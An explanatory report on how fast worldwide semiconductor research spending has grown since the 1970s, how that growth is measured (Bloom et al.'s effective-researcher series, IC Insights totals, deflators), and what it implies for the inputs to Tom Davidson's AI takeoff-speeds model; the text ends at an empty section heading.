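# The growth of semiconductor research spending, its slowdown, and whether an AI takeoff would reverse it

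## What semiconductor research spending is and why AI forecasters study its growth

Semiconductor research and development is the work of designing new computer chips and improving the materials, machines and processes used to make them. The industry spends an unusually large share of its income on it. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* that the industry spent $92 billion on it worldwide in 2019, or 22 percent of chip sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) reports that American chip companies have spent more than 15 percent of sales on research for twenty years. American manufacturers as a whole spend 5 percent, according to NCSES, the US government's statistics office for science and engineering.

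AI forecasters follow semiconductor research spending because AI systems run on chips, and chip research has made computing much cheaper. They care more about the spending's growth rate than its total. After inflation, spending grew by about 10 percent a year in the industry's early decades and by about 4 percent a year from 2000 to 2020. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, an attempt to estimate how quickly AI could go from useful to transformative, raised the possibility that growth would speed up sharply once people recognize how valuable advanced AI is.

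### Who does the research

A few companies, including Intel, both design chips and make them in their own factories. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes that most firms now specialise in one or the other. Design-only firms such as Nvidia pay contract manufacturers to make their chips. One of these manufacturers, Taiwan's TSMC, had over 60 percent of the contract business in 2024. The industry's suppliers also do a lot of research. They include equipment makers such as the Dutch firm ASML, which builds the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and the companies that write the software engineers use to lay out billions of transistors.

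Research money and factory money go to very different places, as the 2019 estimates by Varas and colleagues show.

| Activity | Share of industry research spending | Share of industry capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 53% | 13% |
| Wafer fabrication | 13% | 64% |
| Manufacturing equipment | 9% | 3% |
| Design software and reusable circuit blocks | 3% | under 1% |
| Assembly, packaging and testing | 3% | 13% |

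Most of the rest of the research column is "pre-competitive" research, the basic science that universities, government laboratories and companies publish openly. Varas and colleagues put it at 15 to 20 percent, but this estimate is rough because they had no data for semiconductors and borrowed the range from national research budgets across all fields. They also give design's share as 65 percent in one place, probably because they left basic research out of the total, which would raise 53 percent to roughly that figure. By either figure, more than half of what people call chip research is the design of particular products.

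### What the money pays for

An NCSES survey found that labour made up 66 percent of the $47.4 billion that chip manufacturers spent on research in the United States in 2021. The survey classed 90 percent of the spending as experimental development, meaning work towards a specific product or process, rather than basic or applied research.

TSMC's 2-nanometre process is an example of process research. The "2 nanometres" is now a label for a generation of technology, not a measurement of anything on the chip. The process uses a new transistor structure, the nanosheet, in which the gate that switches the current wraps around thin sheets of silicon. According to TSMC's account of 2025, engineers first settled a baseline recipe for the process, then turned to yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. They also improved the transistors and the wiring between them, and tested whether the result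 would last. Volume production began that year. Meanwhile, other teams were developing two successor processes, A16 and A14, and exploring what might come after. Getting a new transistor out of the laboratory takes a good deal of mundane-sounding work, such as reducing the misalignment between one printed layer and the next.

Chip designers start from a process like that one and decide what to build with it. Nvidia, for example, designed both the Blackwell AI processors it launched in 2024 and a liquid-cooled system that links 72 of them to 36 general-purpose processors. According to Varas and colleagues, designing the main chip of a flagship smartphone takes hundreds of engineers several years and could well cost more than $1 billion. A simpler chip, or one that reuses much of an older design, might cost $20 million to $200 million.

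The two activities support each other but can grow at different rates. Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research in the year to January 2026, according to *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. TSMC, which makes chips for hundreds of customers, spent NT$246 billion (about $7.9 billion) in 2025.

### Research spending and factory spending

Neither figure includes the cost of factories, which companies book as capital expenditure. An advanced plant costs up to $20 billion. TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* list the NT$246 billion of research among the year's operating expenses. On the *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, the company reported capital spending of NT$1.3 trillion, more than five times as much.

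The largest figures in news about chips are nearly always for capital spending. Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, projected about $2.3 trillion of private investment in wafer fabrication between 2024 and 2032, against $720 billion in the ten years to 2022. Forecasters can learn almost nothing about research spending from this tripling. Public money is similarly split. Of the $52 billion in the American CHIPS Act of 2022, $39 billion was for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research.

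Forecasters have reason to separate research spending from spending on factories because the two have different effects. In Davidson's framework, building factories increases the number of chips in the world, while research increases the amount of computing that each dollar's worth of chips delivers. Davidson acknowledges that this is a simplification, since a company with more factories also learns to run them better. Still, adding the two together would obscure what he wants to estimate. It would also count some research twice, because the price a chipmaker pays for a lithography machine includes the cost of the supplier's past research.

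It is harder to decide how much related research to count. Davidson used about $70 billion a year for world semiconductor research, and about $80 billion for 2022 in the Full Takeoff Model, his simulation of how investment and automation speed up AI progress. Both figures are below the $92 billion that Varas and colleagues found for 2019, probably because their total covers the whole supply chain. Davidson also considered a much wider definition, since progress in chips draws on electronics and materials science in general. Computing and electronics research together came to perhaps $400 billion. A much narrower definition, covering only research aimed specifically at AI chips, gave "maybe a few billion" dollars when he wrote. Nvidia's research budget alone is now several times that, though not all of it goes to AI chips.

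The choice matters because a narrow category starts small and can grow fast for years, while a broad one has less room to grow. Davidson thought the narrow category was the better guide over short periods, when designers can still adapt existing processes to AI. He thought the broad one was better over long periods, when further progress would need new kinds of computing. He chose semiconductor research as a whole, and most of the historical data fit that definition best.

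### How to read a growth rate

Statistical agencies often report spending without adjusting for inflation. NCSES, for instance, found that research spending by American chip manufacturers rose 9.8 percent in unadjusted dollars between 2020 and 2021. If general prices had risen by 4 percent over that year, real spending would have risen by about 5.6 percent. Davidson's growth rates for research spending are adjusted for inflation.

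They are also continuous rates, which are less common and treat growth as compounding at every instant instead of once a year. At a continuous rate *g*, spending after *t* years equals the starting level times *e*^(*gt*). Spending therefore grows by *e*^*g* − 1 each year, a little more than *g*, and doubles every 0.693/*g* years.

| Continuous rate | Increase from one year to the next | Doubling time |
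|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.1% | 17.3 years |
| 10% | 10.5% | 6.9 years |
| 17% | 18.5% | 4.1 years |
| 35% | 41.9% | 2.0 years |

Industry bodies use compound annual rates, which measure growth from one year to the next. Varas and colleagues' figure of 7.5 percent annual growth in the chip market from 1990 to 2020 is equivalent to a continuous rate of 7.2 percent. The difference is negligible at low rates but becomes noticeable at 17 percent, Davidson's central guess for how fast research spending might grow in an AI takeoff. He pairs that rate with a doubling time of about 3.5 years, but doubling that quickly takes a continuous rate of nearly 20 percent. His later calculations use 17 percent, so the relevant doubling time is 4.1 years.

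Forecasters like continuous growth rates because they can be added. If one quantity is the product of three others, its continuous growth rate is the sum of theirs. Davidson's whole method relies on such sums.

The last distinction, between annual and cumulative spending, has the largest consequences. Annual spending is what companies spend in one year. Cumulative spending is everything they have spent so far, and economists use it as a stand-in for the stock of knowledge. It is a very rough one, because it counts a dollar from 1975 the same as a dollar from last year and makes no allowance for knowledge going out of date. The two measures can grow at different rates. Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research in the year to January 2026, 43 percent more than the year before. But the company puts its research spending since its founding at over $76.7 billion, and that total grew by only about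 32 percent in the same year.

Davidson's model ties cheaper computing to cumulative spending, so a surge in annual budgets takes a long time to have its full effect. In continuous terms, cumulative spending grows at a rate equal to the current year's spending divided by the total so far. Davidson put that rate at about 6 percent for the whole industry, so the total equaled about 17 years of spending at the current level. If annual spending then starts to grow at 17 percent, cumulative spending will be growing at between 9 and 10 percent after five years and about 13 percent after ten. He estimated that computing would take more than ten years to start improving at the full new pace. He also worried that this estimate was too cautious, because a sudden one-off jump in budgets would shorten the lag and his model allows only for faster steady growth.

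### The question Davidson left open

Davidson argues that before AI can do everything people can do, many important actors (governments of powerful countries, leaders of large technology companies, militaries) will recognise that it could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy. He calls this "wake up" and expects it to happen in a moment, or at least over a fairly short period. He expects investment to then rise about as fast as physically possible. Wake up would happen at the latest when AI systems are producing that much value, and he thinks impressive demonstrations will probably trigger it much sooner.

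Davidson had trouble using the history of chip research spending to estimate how fast it would grow after wake-up. Spending grew by about 10 percent a year at first, and the rate then gradually declined, but the incentive after wake-up would be far stronger than any in that record. In his example, a company about to spend $1 trillion on computing for a single training run would find it worth paying $500 billion for research that doubled the computing each dollar buys. The $500 billion is about seven times what the entire industry was spending on research in a year.

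On the other hand, the surge would start from a much larger base. Growing by 10 percent is harder for an industry that already spends $70 billion a year, most of it on specialists' pay, than for a young one with a few laboratories. At Davidson's 17 percent, the first year would require about $13 billion of additional research and many engineers who currently do other work. The base has probably grown since he wrote. He used chip sales of about $550 billion a year, and LaRocca (2026), in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, reports $795.6 billion for 2025. Davidson wrote of the stronger incentive and the larger base, "I'm not sure how these net out."

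His question is about human researchers and ordinary equipment. He left out the value of AI systems that do chip research themselves, which he dealt with separately. Company accounts don't separate the two, and the distinction may be getting harder to draw. NVIDIA's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* attributes part of the rise in the company's operating expenses, most of which are for research, to computing and infrastructure.

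The answer matters because Davidson forecasts AI progress by multiplying three quantities, which Open Philanthropy's summary lists as computation per dollar, the quality of AI software, and the money spent on the largest training run. Computation per dollar had recently been doubling about every three years. Davidson estimates that if research spending grew at 17 percent for long enough, the doubling time would fall to about nine months, and AI developers could then train much larger systems on the same budget.

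## How the research effort is measured

Nobody keeps a running count of the people who work on better chips. Davidson's history of research spending relies on an estimate that Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) made for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving by a constant percentage each year. One of their test cases was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years. They found that keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

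Bloom and colleagues estimate that semiconductor research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8 percent a year. They added up company research budgets, removed research unrelated to chips, and divided by wages. Each step involved judgement, and the industry-wide alternatives they tried give increases ranging from 8-fold to 26-fold.

### From company accounts to effective researchers

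Bloom and colleagues started with the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world. Most of the figures came from Compustat, a database of company accounts, and annual reports filled a few gaps for companies such as Siemens and Samsung. They included firms that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, because a list of today's leading firms would miss much of the spending in 1971 and exaggerate the growth since.

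Conglomerates such as IBM, RCA and Toshiba did research on many things besides chips, and their accounts don't list chip research separately. In *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) used patents to estimate how much of each budget went to semiconductors. Patent offices sort inventions into technology classes, and semiconductors have their own, H01L. If 20 percent of a company's U.S. patents fell into that class, averaged over several years, the researchers counted 20 percent of its research budget as semiconductor research.

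They made two versions of the measure, which differ in how they treat companies that mostly make chips. The "broad" version counts the whole research budget of a specialist such as Intel and uses patents to weight only the conglomerates. The "narrow" version weights every company by the share of its patents that are in the semiconductor class. For Intel, that share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent by 2010, so the narrow version counts only about a twelfth of its research in 2010.

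A twelfth is probably too little for Davidson's purposes. H01L covers semiconductor devices and ways of making them, while patents on how a processor is organised mostly fall into other classes. The narrow version is a reasonable guide to the research that shrinks transistors, which is what Moore's law is about. But computation per dollar also depends on chip design, which receives more than half of the industry's research money.

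In some variants, Bloom and colleagues also halved the budgets of conglomerates and of newer firms, such as Micron and SK Hynix, that focus on memory chips or chips for televisions and cars. Even these companies' semiconductor patents may have little to do with processors.

The last step was to divide the total by a wage. The result is the number of "effective researchers", meaning the number of highly educated workers that the research budget could have hired:

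*S* = (*p*₁*R*₁ + *p*₂*R*₂ + … ) / *w*

Here *R* is a company's research budget in a given year, *p* is the share of it that counts as semiconductor research, and *w* is the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The table gives the results for 1971 to 2014.

| Version | Rise in effective researchers | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 18-fold | 6.8% |
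| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Narrow, conglomerates halved | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| Broad, conglomerates halved | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% |
| Intel and AMD only, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% |

Bloom and colleagues present these numbers as falls in research productivity. They assume that transistor counts grew by a steady 35 percent a year, so productivity falls by the same factor as the number of researchers rises. The headline figure appears to be the broad version without the halving. Halving the conglomerates' research raises the growth rate, so they made up a larger part of the total in 1971 than in 2014. The Intel rows are of little use to a forecaster because Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research that year, so nearly any later budget would look like explosive growth.

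Whether equipment makers belong in the total depends on the question being asked. In a related analysis of the productivity of American chip factories, Bloom and colleagues calculated results with and without them. Official statistics treat equipment as a separate industry, which is a reason to leave it out. But if a machine's price understates its worth to the buyer, some of the benefit of the equipment maker's research shows up in the chipmaker's productivity. Davidson included equipment makers because he wants to explain the cost of computing, which better lithography lowers no matter which company paid for the research.

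### Why an early draft had a 78-fold rise

A January 2017 draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues) put the rise at 78-fold, or 10.1 percent a year. The difference comes from a change in the list of companies, not from the deflator, because the draft already divided by the same college wage.

For the draft, Bloom and colleagues used a series that the economist Unni Pillai had helped them compile. It counted a fixed fraction of each diversified firm's research, such as 21 percent of Motorola's and 50 percent of Texas Instruments'. It still left out fifteen other large companies, including AT&T, IBM, RCA, Hitachi, Philips and Siemens. Bloom and colleagues wrote in a note that they were working on patent data to include these companies.

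Intel's share of the 1971 total fell from 2.7 percent in the draft to 0.4 percent in the later version. If both versions count Intel's 1971 budget in full, the estimate of the whole industry's research that year must have grown about sevenfold. The 2014 estimate must have grown by only about half, because the rise from 1971 to 2014 fell from 78-fold in the draft to 18-fold in the later version. The draft had left out nearly all the chip research done by the old conglomerates, which accounted for most of the industry's research in the early 1970s.

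Pillai had warned that leaving out AT&T and IBM might overstate growth "slightly", but correcting for the omission took more than three percentage points off the annual rate. The early 1970s data are the hardest to get right, and every long-run growth rate starts from them.

### Dividing by wages or by prices

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses the narrow patent-weighted series that includes equipment makers. It takes the spending figures before they are divided by wages, extends them past 2015 based on recent growth, and adjusts them for general inflation. Its series therefore measures real spending, while Bloom and colleagues' series measures effective researchers.

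The two deflators give different growth rates for the same spending. The blog Nintil used the Bloom data to add up research spending by TSMC and the equipment makers in 1995 and 2015, and it quotes the wage and inflation figures needed to calculate growth with either deflator.

| | 1995 | 2015 | Rise | Continuous growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in unadjusted dollars | $81.2 million | $1,263 million | 15.6-fold | 13.7% |
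| Graduate wage | $48,450 | $92,898 | 1.9-fold | 3.3% |
| General prices | 1.00 | 1.555 | 1.6-fold | 2.2% |
| Effective researchers (spending ÷ wage) | 1,675 | 13,600 | 8.1-fold | 10.5% |
| Real spending (1995 dollars) | $81.2 million | $812 million | 10.0-fold | 11.5% |

Graduate pay rose about one percentage point a year faster than prices, so real spending grew about one point faster than the number of graduates it could hire. Nintil concluded that the choice of deflator made hardly any difference, but only because it mistakenly divided by 1.8 instead of 1.555 to remove inflation of 55.5 percent.

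Davidson expected a gap in this direction. It matters little when spending grows at 10 percent a year, but more at the 4 percent he gives for 2000 to 2020. If graduate pay rose faster than prices by a similar margin over those years, the number of effective researchers grew by only about 3 percent a year.

Economists who study research productivity prefer to adjust research spending for wages rather than prices because pay rises faster than prices in a growing economy. A laboratory with the same staff therefore costs more each year even after inflation, and adjusting only for inflation makes it appear to be expanding. Bloom and colleagues add that the wage method partly accounts for talent. If a company hires less able people at lower pay, its budget rises by less, and so does the count of effective researchers.

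Bloom and colleagues also worried that their deflator, average graduate pay, rose too slowly. More people now go to college, so the average graduate may be less exceptional than in 1971. Average graduate pay would then understate how much the pay of a researcher of constant ability has risen. When they added one percentage point a year to wage growth, growth in effective researchers fell to 5.8 percent a year, or about 12-fold in all. Using output per person as the deflator instead gave 5.6 percent, or about 11-fold. Switching between the narrow and headline versions changes the growth rate more, by two percentage points a year.

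Real spending is easier to use for Davidson's question because investors and governments set budgets. He also estimated the returns to research from real spending, so the forecast he puts into the model must be of real spending too. Using a growth rate for effective researchers instead would give the wrong answer.

Neither deflator uses the pay of chip engineers, which could matter a great deal if spending surged. Companies competing for a limited number of specialists would push up their salaries, but general prices and the average graduate's income would rise much less. Real spending could then grow at 17 percent a year while the number of engineers grew far more slowly. The wage deflator also uses American incomes, although much of the research takes place in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe.

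### How much of the industry to count

Patent weighting is useful for measuring growth over decades, but totals for a single year usually come from market researchers and industry associations. Davidson's $80 billion for 2022 came from the market research firm IC Insights. The firm's *Semiconductor R&D To Nudge Higher Through 2024* explains that its totals cover companies that design chips, make them or do both. They exclude suppliers of equipment and materials and firms that package and test chips. IC Insights' *Semiconductor R&D Spending Will Step Up After Slowing* lists further exclusions, among them universities, government laboratories and research cooperatives such as Imec in Belgium.

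These exclusions explain most of the gap between Davidson's figures and Varas and colleagues' figure of $92 billion. Design and wafer fabrication made up about $61 billion of that total, which is reasonably close to the $70 billion Davidson used for a slightly later date.

Davidson's growth history and his base therefore also cover the industry differently. The history includes equipment makers and gives little weight to chip design, while the base leaves out equipment makers and counts design in full. Combining them can introduce error because parts of the industry grow at different rates. Davidson found that between 2016 and 2021 research grew 17 percent a year at ASML and 19 percent at Nvidia, while he put TSMC's growth at 4 to 5 percent.

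National statistics are a poor substitute for either source. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) analysed American business research using the category "semiconductor and other electronic components", which mixes chips with simpler parts. ITIF (2026) compared American and Chinese companies using a European Union database of the world's largest research spenders, but none of the nine sectors it sorted them into is chipmaking. SIA's *Sparking Innovation* (2020) is specifically about chips, but it covers the effect of federal research funding on the American economy. None of these reports gives a world total.

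The boundary also affects how far research spending could surge. In the Full Takeoff Model, research spending can grow until it reaches 3 percent of world output, which Davidson puts at about $2.5 trillion. The table shows how long spending would take to reach that limit if it grew 17 percent a year from each of the three bases he considered. For AI chips, the table uses $4 billion, roughly Nvidia's research budget in 2021.

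| Research counted | Base | Growth possible before the ceiling | Years at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips only | about $4 billion | 625-fold | 38 |
| All semiconductors | $70 billion | 36-fold | 21 |
| All computing and electronics | $400 billion | 6-fold | 11 |

The AI-chip row is artificial, since nobody expects 3 percent of world output to be spent on designing one kind of chip. The other two rows show a real difference. The $400 billion comes from a rough estimate that computing and electronics account for a fifth of the world's research. Starting from that figure would halve the length of the surge.

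Measured past growth also depends on what is counted. According to IC Insights, research spending by the whole chip industry rose by 3.3 percent a year from 2008 to 2013 and 3.6 percent a year from 2013 to 2018. Davidson's 17 percent would be a sharp acceleration from those rates, but slightly slower than Nvidia's past growth. But a company or a product category can grow by drawing engineers away from other chip work, which the industry as a whole can't do. The narrower the category, the more of its growth may come from people changing jobs within the industry.

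Davidson noticed that the choice of category could reverse one of his predictions. His model predicts that computation per dollar will improve more slowly during the 2020s, because cumulative spending on all semiconductors grows more and more slowly until wake-up. If he counted only AI chips, cumulative spending might well be speeding up, and the model could then predict faster improvement.

### Objections to the data

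The Bloom estimate has drawn a lot of criticism, much of it about the paper's conclusions and some about the spending data. Only the criticism of the data bears directly on how fast research grew.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed criticism in *Issues with Bloom et al's “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*. They object that Bloom et al. define an idea inconsistently, as whatever raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage for chips, but as whatever adds a fixed amount to life expectancy for medicine. The definition matters because, by their calculation, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors to a chip. They also reject total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, as a measure of innovation across a whole economy.

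Neither point affects the spending figures. Davidson relates spending directly to computation per dollar, so he does not need to define an idea. Bloom and his co-authors replied in September 2021, and Guzey and colleagues print the reply as an appendix. In it, Bloom and his co-authors agreed that ideas have no natural unit. They said their subject was exponential growth, which is getting harder to achieve if research has to keep expanding to sustain it.

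A more recent dispute is also about output. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) presents a study of American firms over 45 years that found the average number of patents per unit of research had risen. Someone who measures output in patents can accept every number in the Bloom spending series and still reject the Bloom paper's claim that ideas are getting harder to find.

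The blog Nintil examined the spending data and found the selection of companies odd. The data include Broadcom and Analog Devices, though it is doubtful that either ever made a processor that set the pace for Moore's law. ASML is listed with the chipmakers instead of the equipment makers. Intel's budget is larger than those of all the companies in the equipment category combined. Intel also increased its research 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, compared with 2.4-fold at its rival AMD, yet AMD's processors later improved faster. The blog suggests that Intel may have become worse at research.

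Intel's weight is a fair objection to the broad version, but a much weaker one to Davidson's series, in which the patent weighting removes most of Intel's later research. Nintil also left out Intel and the other chip designers, got the 8.1-fold rise in the table of deflators above, and took this as confirmation of the paper's narrow estimate of 8-fold. But the narrow estimate covers 43 years and Nintil's covers 20, so Nintil's series grew about twice as fast. TSMC was young in 1995, and like Intel in 1971 it makes growth look faster than it was across the industry. Nintil is still right that no plausible selection of companies gives a constant number of researchers.

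Guzey and colleagues tried to show that the 18-fold rise could disappear altogether. They did this in four steps.

- Using the narrow version reduces 18-fold to 8-fold. This is one of the paper's own alternatives.
- Semiconductor patents now cover more things that have nothing to do with processors, such as solar cells and sensors. If the number of such uses doubled, 8-fold becomes 4-fold, or about 3.2 percent a year.
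- The most gifted engineers may have left for software. If the typical chip researcher slipped from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th, and so had a quarter as many ideas, the remaining rise vanishes.
- Older and more bureaucratic companies may need twice as many people for the same result, which would turn no change into a fall by half.

The first two steps concern the spending data. The second is a good point, but its number is invented, since nobody has measured how much of the patent class is irrelevant to computing. The fourth step is a possible reason for falling productivity, but it doesn't belong in a measure of effort, because people doing research at a slow-moving company should still be counted.

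The talent step has the largest effect on the result and the weakest support. Guzey and colleagues based it on studies that followed mathematically gifted young people, in which the very top group was at least six times as likely as a group slightly below it to reach milestones such as a patent or a science doctorate. The chance of becoming a scientist doesn't measure how many ideas a working chip engineer has. Guzey and colleagues described the four steps as a hypothetical exercise and thought it extremely unlikely that the true number of researchers had stayed constant.

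Bloom and his co-authors replied by asking whether anyone really believes that as many researchers of equal quality were working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. This is a persuasive argument that research effort grew, but it doesn't establish how fast, and the difference between a growth rate of 3 percent and one of 7 percent matters to a forecaster.

Their adjustment for talent also works only if pay matches ability. Guzey and colleagues point out that the paper gives no evidence for this, and that the pay gap between a company's best and average researchers tends to be smaller than the gap in what they contribute. If so, an industry that loses its best people can get less done even though its spending and its measured number of effective researchers stay the same. The same would apply to an industry that doubled its staff in four years by hiring from finance and physics, which Davidson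 expects to supply many of the recruits.

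## How fast research spending grew from the 1970s to 2020

Chip companies spent roughly $0.4 billion on research worldwide in 1978 and $68.4 billion in 2020. Growth was fastest at the start, probably exceeded 10 percent a year after inflation until 2000, and fell to about 2 percent in the 2010s. Davidson's summary in the *Takeoff speeds report* puts growth at about 10 percent at first and about 4 percent from 2000 to 2020. It is right that growth slowed, but the 4 percent figure is at the upper end of what the best worldwide data series supports. The 10 percent figure depends heavily on which companies one counts, and it may describe only a few years in the 1970s and 1980s.

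### The world total

IC Insights has the longest series on research spending, though it excludes equipment suppliers. The firm's bulletins give dollar totals for most years after 2010 but only clues for earlier years, so the earlier figures below are estimates. The last column adjusts for US consumer price inflation.

| Period | Spending at start | Spending at end | Nominal growth per year | Real growth per year |
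|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1990 | about $0.4 billion | $5–6 billion | about 24% | about 17% |
| 1990–2000 | $5–6 billion | $22–30 billion | 14–20% | 11–16% |
| 2000–2005 | $22–30 billion | $38 billion | 5–12% | 2–9% |
| 2005–2008 | $38 billion | $46 billion | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| 2008–2013 | $46 billion | $54 billion | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 2013–2018 | $54 billion | $64.6 billion | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| 2018–2020 | $64.6 billion | $68.4 billion | 2.9% | 1.4% |

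Estimates of research spending in 1978 differ. The trade magazine Electronic Design, summarising IC Insights' 2019 report, says research spending grew 14.5 percent a year from 1978 to 2018, while sales grew 12.0 percent. Those rates would put research at 5.4 percent of sales in 1978. But Semiconductor Digest, drawing on the same firm's 2013 report, puts the share at 7 to 8 percent in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which implies that research spending grew about 13.5 percent a year. The 14.5 percent growth rate may be a copying error, because IC Insights gives the same number for the average share of sales spent on research.

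The estimate for 1990 applies the 10 to 12 percent of sales that IC Insights reports for the early 1990s to a market of about $50 billion. The estimate for 2000 is a range based on 2001, when research spending fell 10 percent. Research spending in 2001 was above the long-run average of 14.5 percent of sales and no higher than the record of 17.5 percent reached in 2008. The industry association put 2001 sales at $139 billion, and IC Insights' sales totals tend to be up to 10 percent higher, so research spending that year was between $20 billion and $27 billion.

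Even the newer figures are uncertain. IC Insights first put total research spending for 2020 at $68.4 billion. A 2022 bulletin in Semiconductor Digest gives $71.4 billion as the total for 2021, but it also lists the ten biggest spenders at $52.6 billion, or 65 percent of the industry total, which implies a total of about $81 billion. The $71.4 billion is probably a revised figure for 2020. If so, the base for measuring any later surge is 4 percent larger than the first estimate.

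### How well Davidson's two rates hold up

IC Insights' figures imply faster early growth than Davidson's 10 percent. Exchange rates may explain part of the gap, since the yen roughly doubled against the dollar in the late 1980s, doubling the dollar value of Japanese research budgets. Differences in which companies are counted probably matter too, because Davidson's source includes the slower-growing conglomerates.

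Davidson's estimate also has a problem in the other direction, because he used the narrow patent-weighted series from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which the number of effective researchers grew by 4.8 percent a year from 1971 to 2014. Real spending may have grown a little faster, perhaps by 5 to 6 percent a year, because graduate pay outpaced prices for much of the period. If spending grew by 4 percent a year after 2000, its growth can only have averaged 5 to 7 percent a year between 1971 and 2000, so a rate of 10 percent could have lasted for only part of those three decades. The paper's headline series, which grew by 6.8 percent a year, would allow spending growth of 8 to 10 percent a year until 2000.

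Davidson gives no dates for the 10 percent figure. It would be weaker evidence for a future surge if it covered only the first years, when the whole industry spent less on research than one large chip company does today.

None of these series includes government money. SIA reports that federal funding for semiconductor research was more than double private funding around 1980, and that by 2019 companies were spending 23 times as much as the government. SIA was arguing for more federal money, so it had a reason to pick a striking comparison. But if the comparison is right, total American research spending was at least three times company spending in 1980 and only 4 percent more than company spending in 2019. Including federal money would then lower the growth rate of American research spending over those four decades by about 2.6 percentage points a year. Some of the early boom came from companies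 replacing the Pentagon and other agencies as the main funders.

Davidson puts growth at about 4 percent a year for 2000 to 2020, but he writes "recently 5%" in his summary of the inputs to his forecast and assumes 5 percent a year until wake-up. He doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps 4 percent is the average over two decades and 5 percent is his reading of the last few years. Over 20 years, spending would grow by a factor of 2.2 at 4 percent a year and 2.7 at 5 percent.

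IC Insights' data support the lower number, or an even lower one. They imply real growth of 2 to 4 percent from 2000 to 2020, and about 2 percent from 2008 to 2018. Davidson's series includes equipment makers, whose research spending may have grown faster, and its figures after 2015 are his own extrapolation.

### Whether growth fell gradually or in steps

IC Insights describes a slowdown that has gone on since the 1980s, and Davidson writes that growth "gradually declined". The slumps suggest a less even story. According to Design & Reuse's *Industry R&D Spending To Rise 4% After Hitting Record in 2020* (2021), one of several IC Insights bulletins that the trade site republished, industry research spending has fallen in only four years since the end of the 1970s:

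- 2001, by 10 percent, when the dot-com boom collapsed
- 2002, by 1 percent
- 2009, by 10 percent, after the financial crisis
- 2019, by 1 percent

Research spending did not fall in the 1980s or 1990s, even in the severe chip recession of 1985 and 1986. Research budgets also held up far better than sales when sales dropped by 32 percent in 2001 and 12 percent in 2019. But Semiconductor Digest puts research at 17.5 percent of sales in both 2008 and 2009, so in the 2009 slump the two fell by about the same proportion.

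Nominal growth averaged 14 to 20 percent a year in the 1990s, 5 to 10 percent from 2000 to 2008, and 3.5 percent from 2008 to 2018. The average fell sharply from each period to the next, partly because the later periods include the slumps themselves. Measured from the low points in 2002 and 2009, growth was about 10 to 15 percent a year through 2008 and 5.1 percent a year through 2018. These rates are higher partly because they include the recovery from each slump, but growth after 2009 was still no more than about half what it had been between the two slumps.

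Growth was also uneven in the 2010s. Spending grew by 8.6 percent a year from 2009 to 2012 as the industry recovered, then by only 1.6 percent a year to 2016, barely more than inflation. Growth picked up to 4.9 percent a year from 2016 to 2020, before the AI boom.

On balance, steps down in growth in 2001 and 2009 fit the data after 1990 better than a smooth decline does. The earlier data are too coarse to settle whether growth was already falling in the 1980s, but *The R&D Crisis* (Hutcheson 2005), a presentation by the head of the research firm VLSI Research, gives some reason to think it was. It reports that spending on each new generation of chip technology grew by an average of 33 percent a year before companies pooled research in consortia, and by 12 percent a year afterwards. SEMATECH, the best-known American consortium, dates from 1987. However, the first period starts in 1957, when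 spending was so low that almost any increase would have been a large percentage.

In Davidson's figures, cumulative research spending grew by 8.5 percent a year from 1970 to 2008 and by 5.4 percent a year from 2008 to 2018. We can't use these rates to tell how fast annual spending grew, because the growth rate of a running total changes slowly even when annual budgets change sharply.

### Which companies kept growing

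Research spending barely grew between 2012 and 2016, and it grew even more slowly outside Intel. Intel's research budget rose from $10.1 billion to $12.7 billion over those years, according to Semiconductor Digest and IC Insights' *Intel Continues to Drive Semiconductor Industry R&D Spending* (2017). Other companies' combined spending rose from $42.9 billion to $43.8 billion, or 0.5 percent a year, which was a decline after inflation. From 2016 to 2020, Intel's spending rose only to $12.9 billion, while the rest of the industry's grew by about 6 percent a year.

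Growth also became concentrated among the biggest spenders. Design & Reuse's *Semiconductor R&D Growth Slows in 2015* (2016) puts spending at $30.8 billion for the top ten companies and $25.6 billion for all others. Five years later, the top ten were spending $43.5 billion and the others $24.9 billion. Figures for a few leading companies would therefore greatly overstate the industry's growth rate. The typical small firm did not necessarily cut back, because the membership of the top ten changed and mergers moved some smaller companies' research into it.

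Growth varies even more between individual companies. According to Semiconductor Digest, TSMC's research spending grew by an average of 25 percent a year from 1998 to 2012, and Samsung's by about 5 percent a year from 2001. TSMC raised its research budget by 24 percent in 2020. Davidson's figure of 4 to 5 percent for TSMC looks too low. He lists it as an example of slow growth at a company facing strong demand.

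### How the choice of years changes the answer

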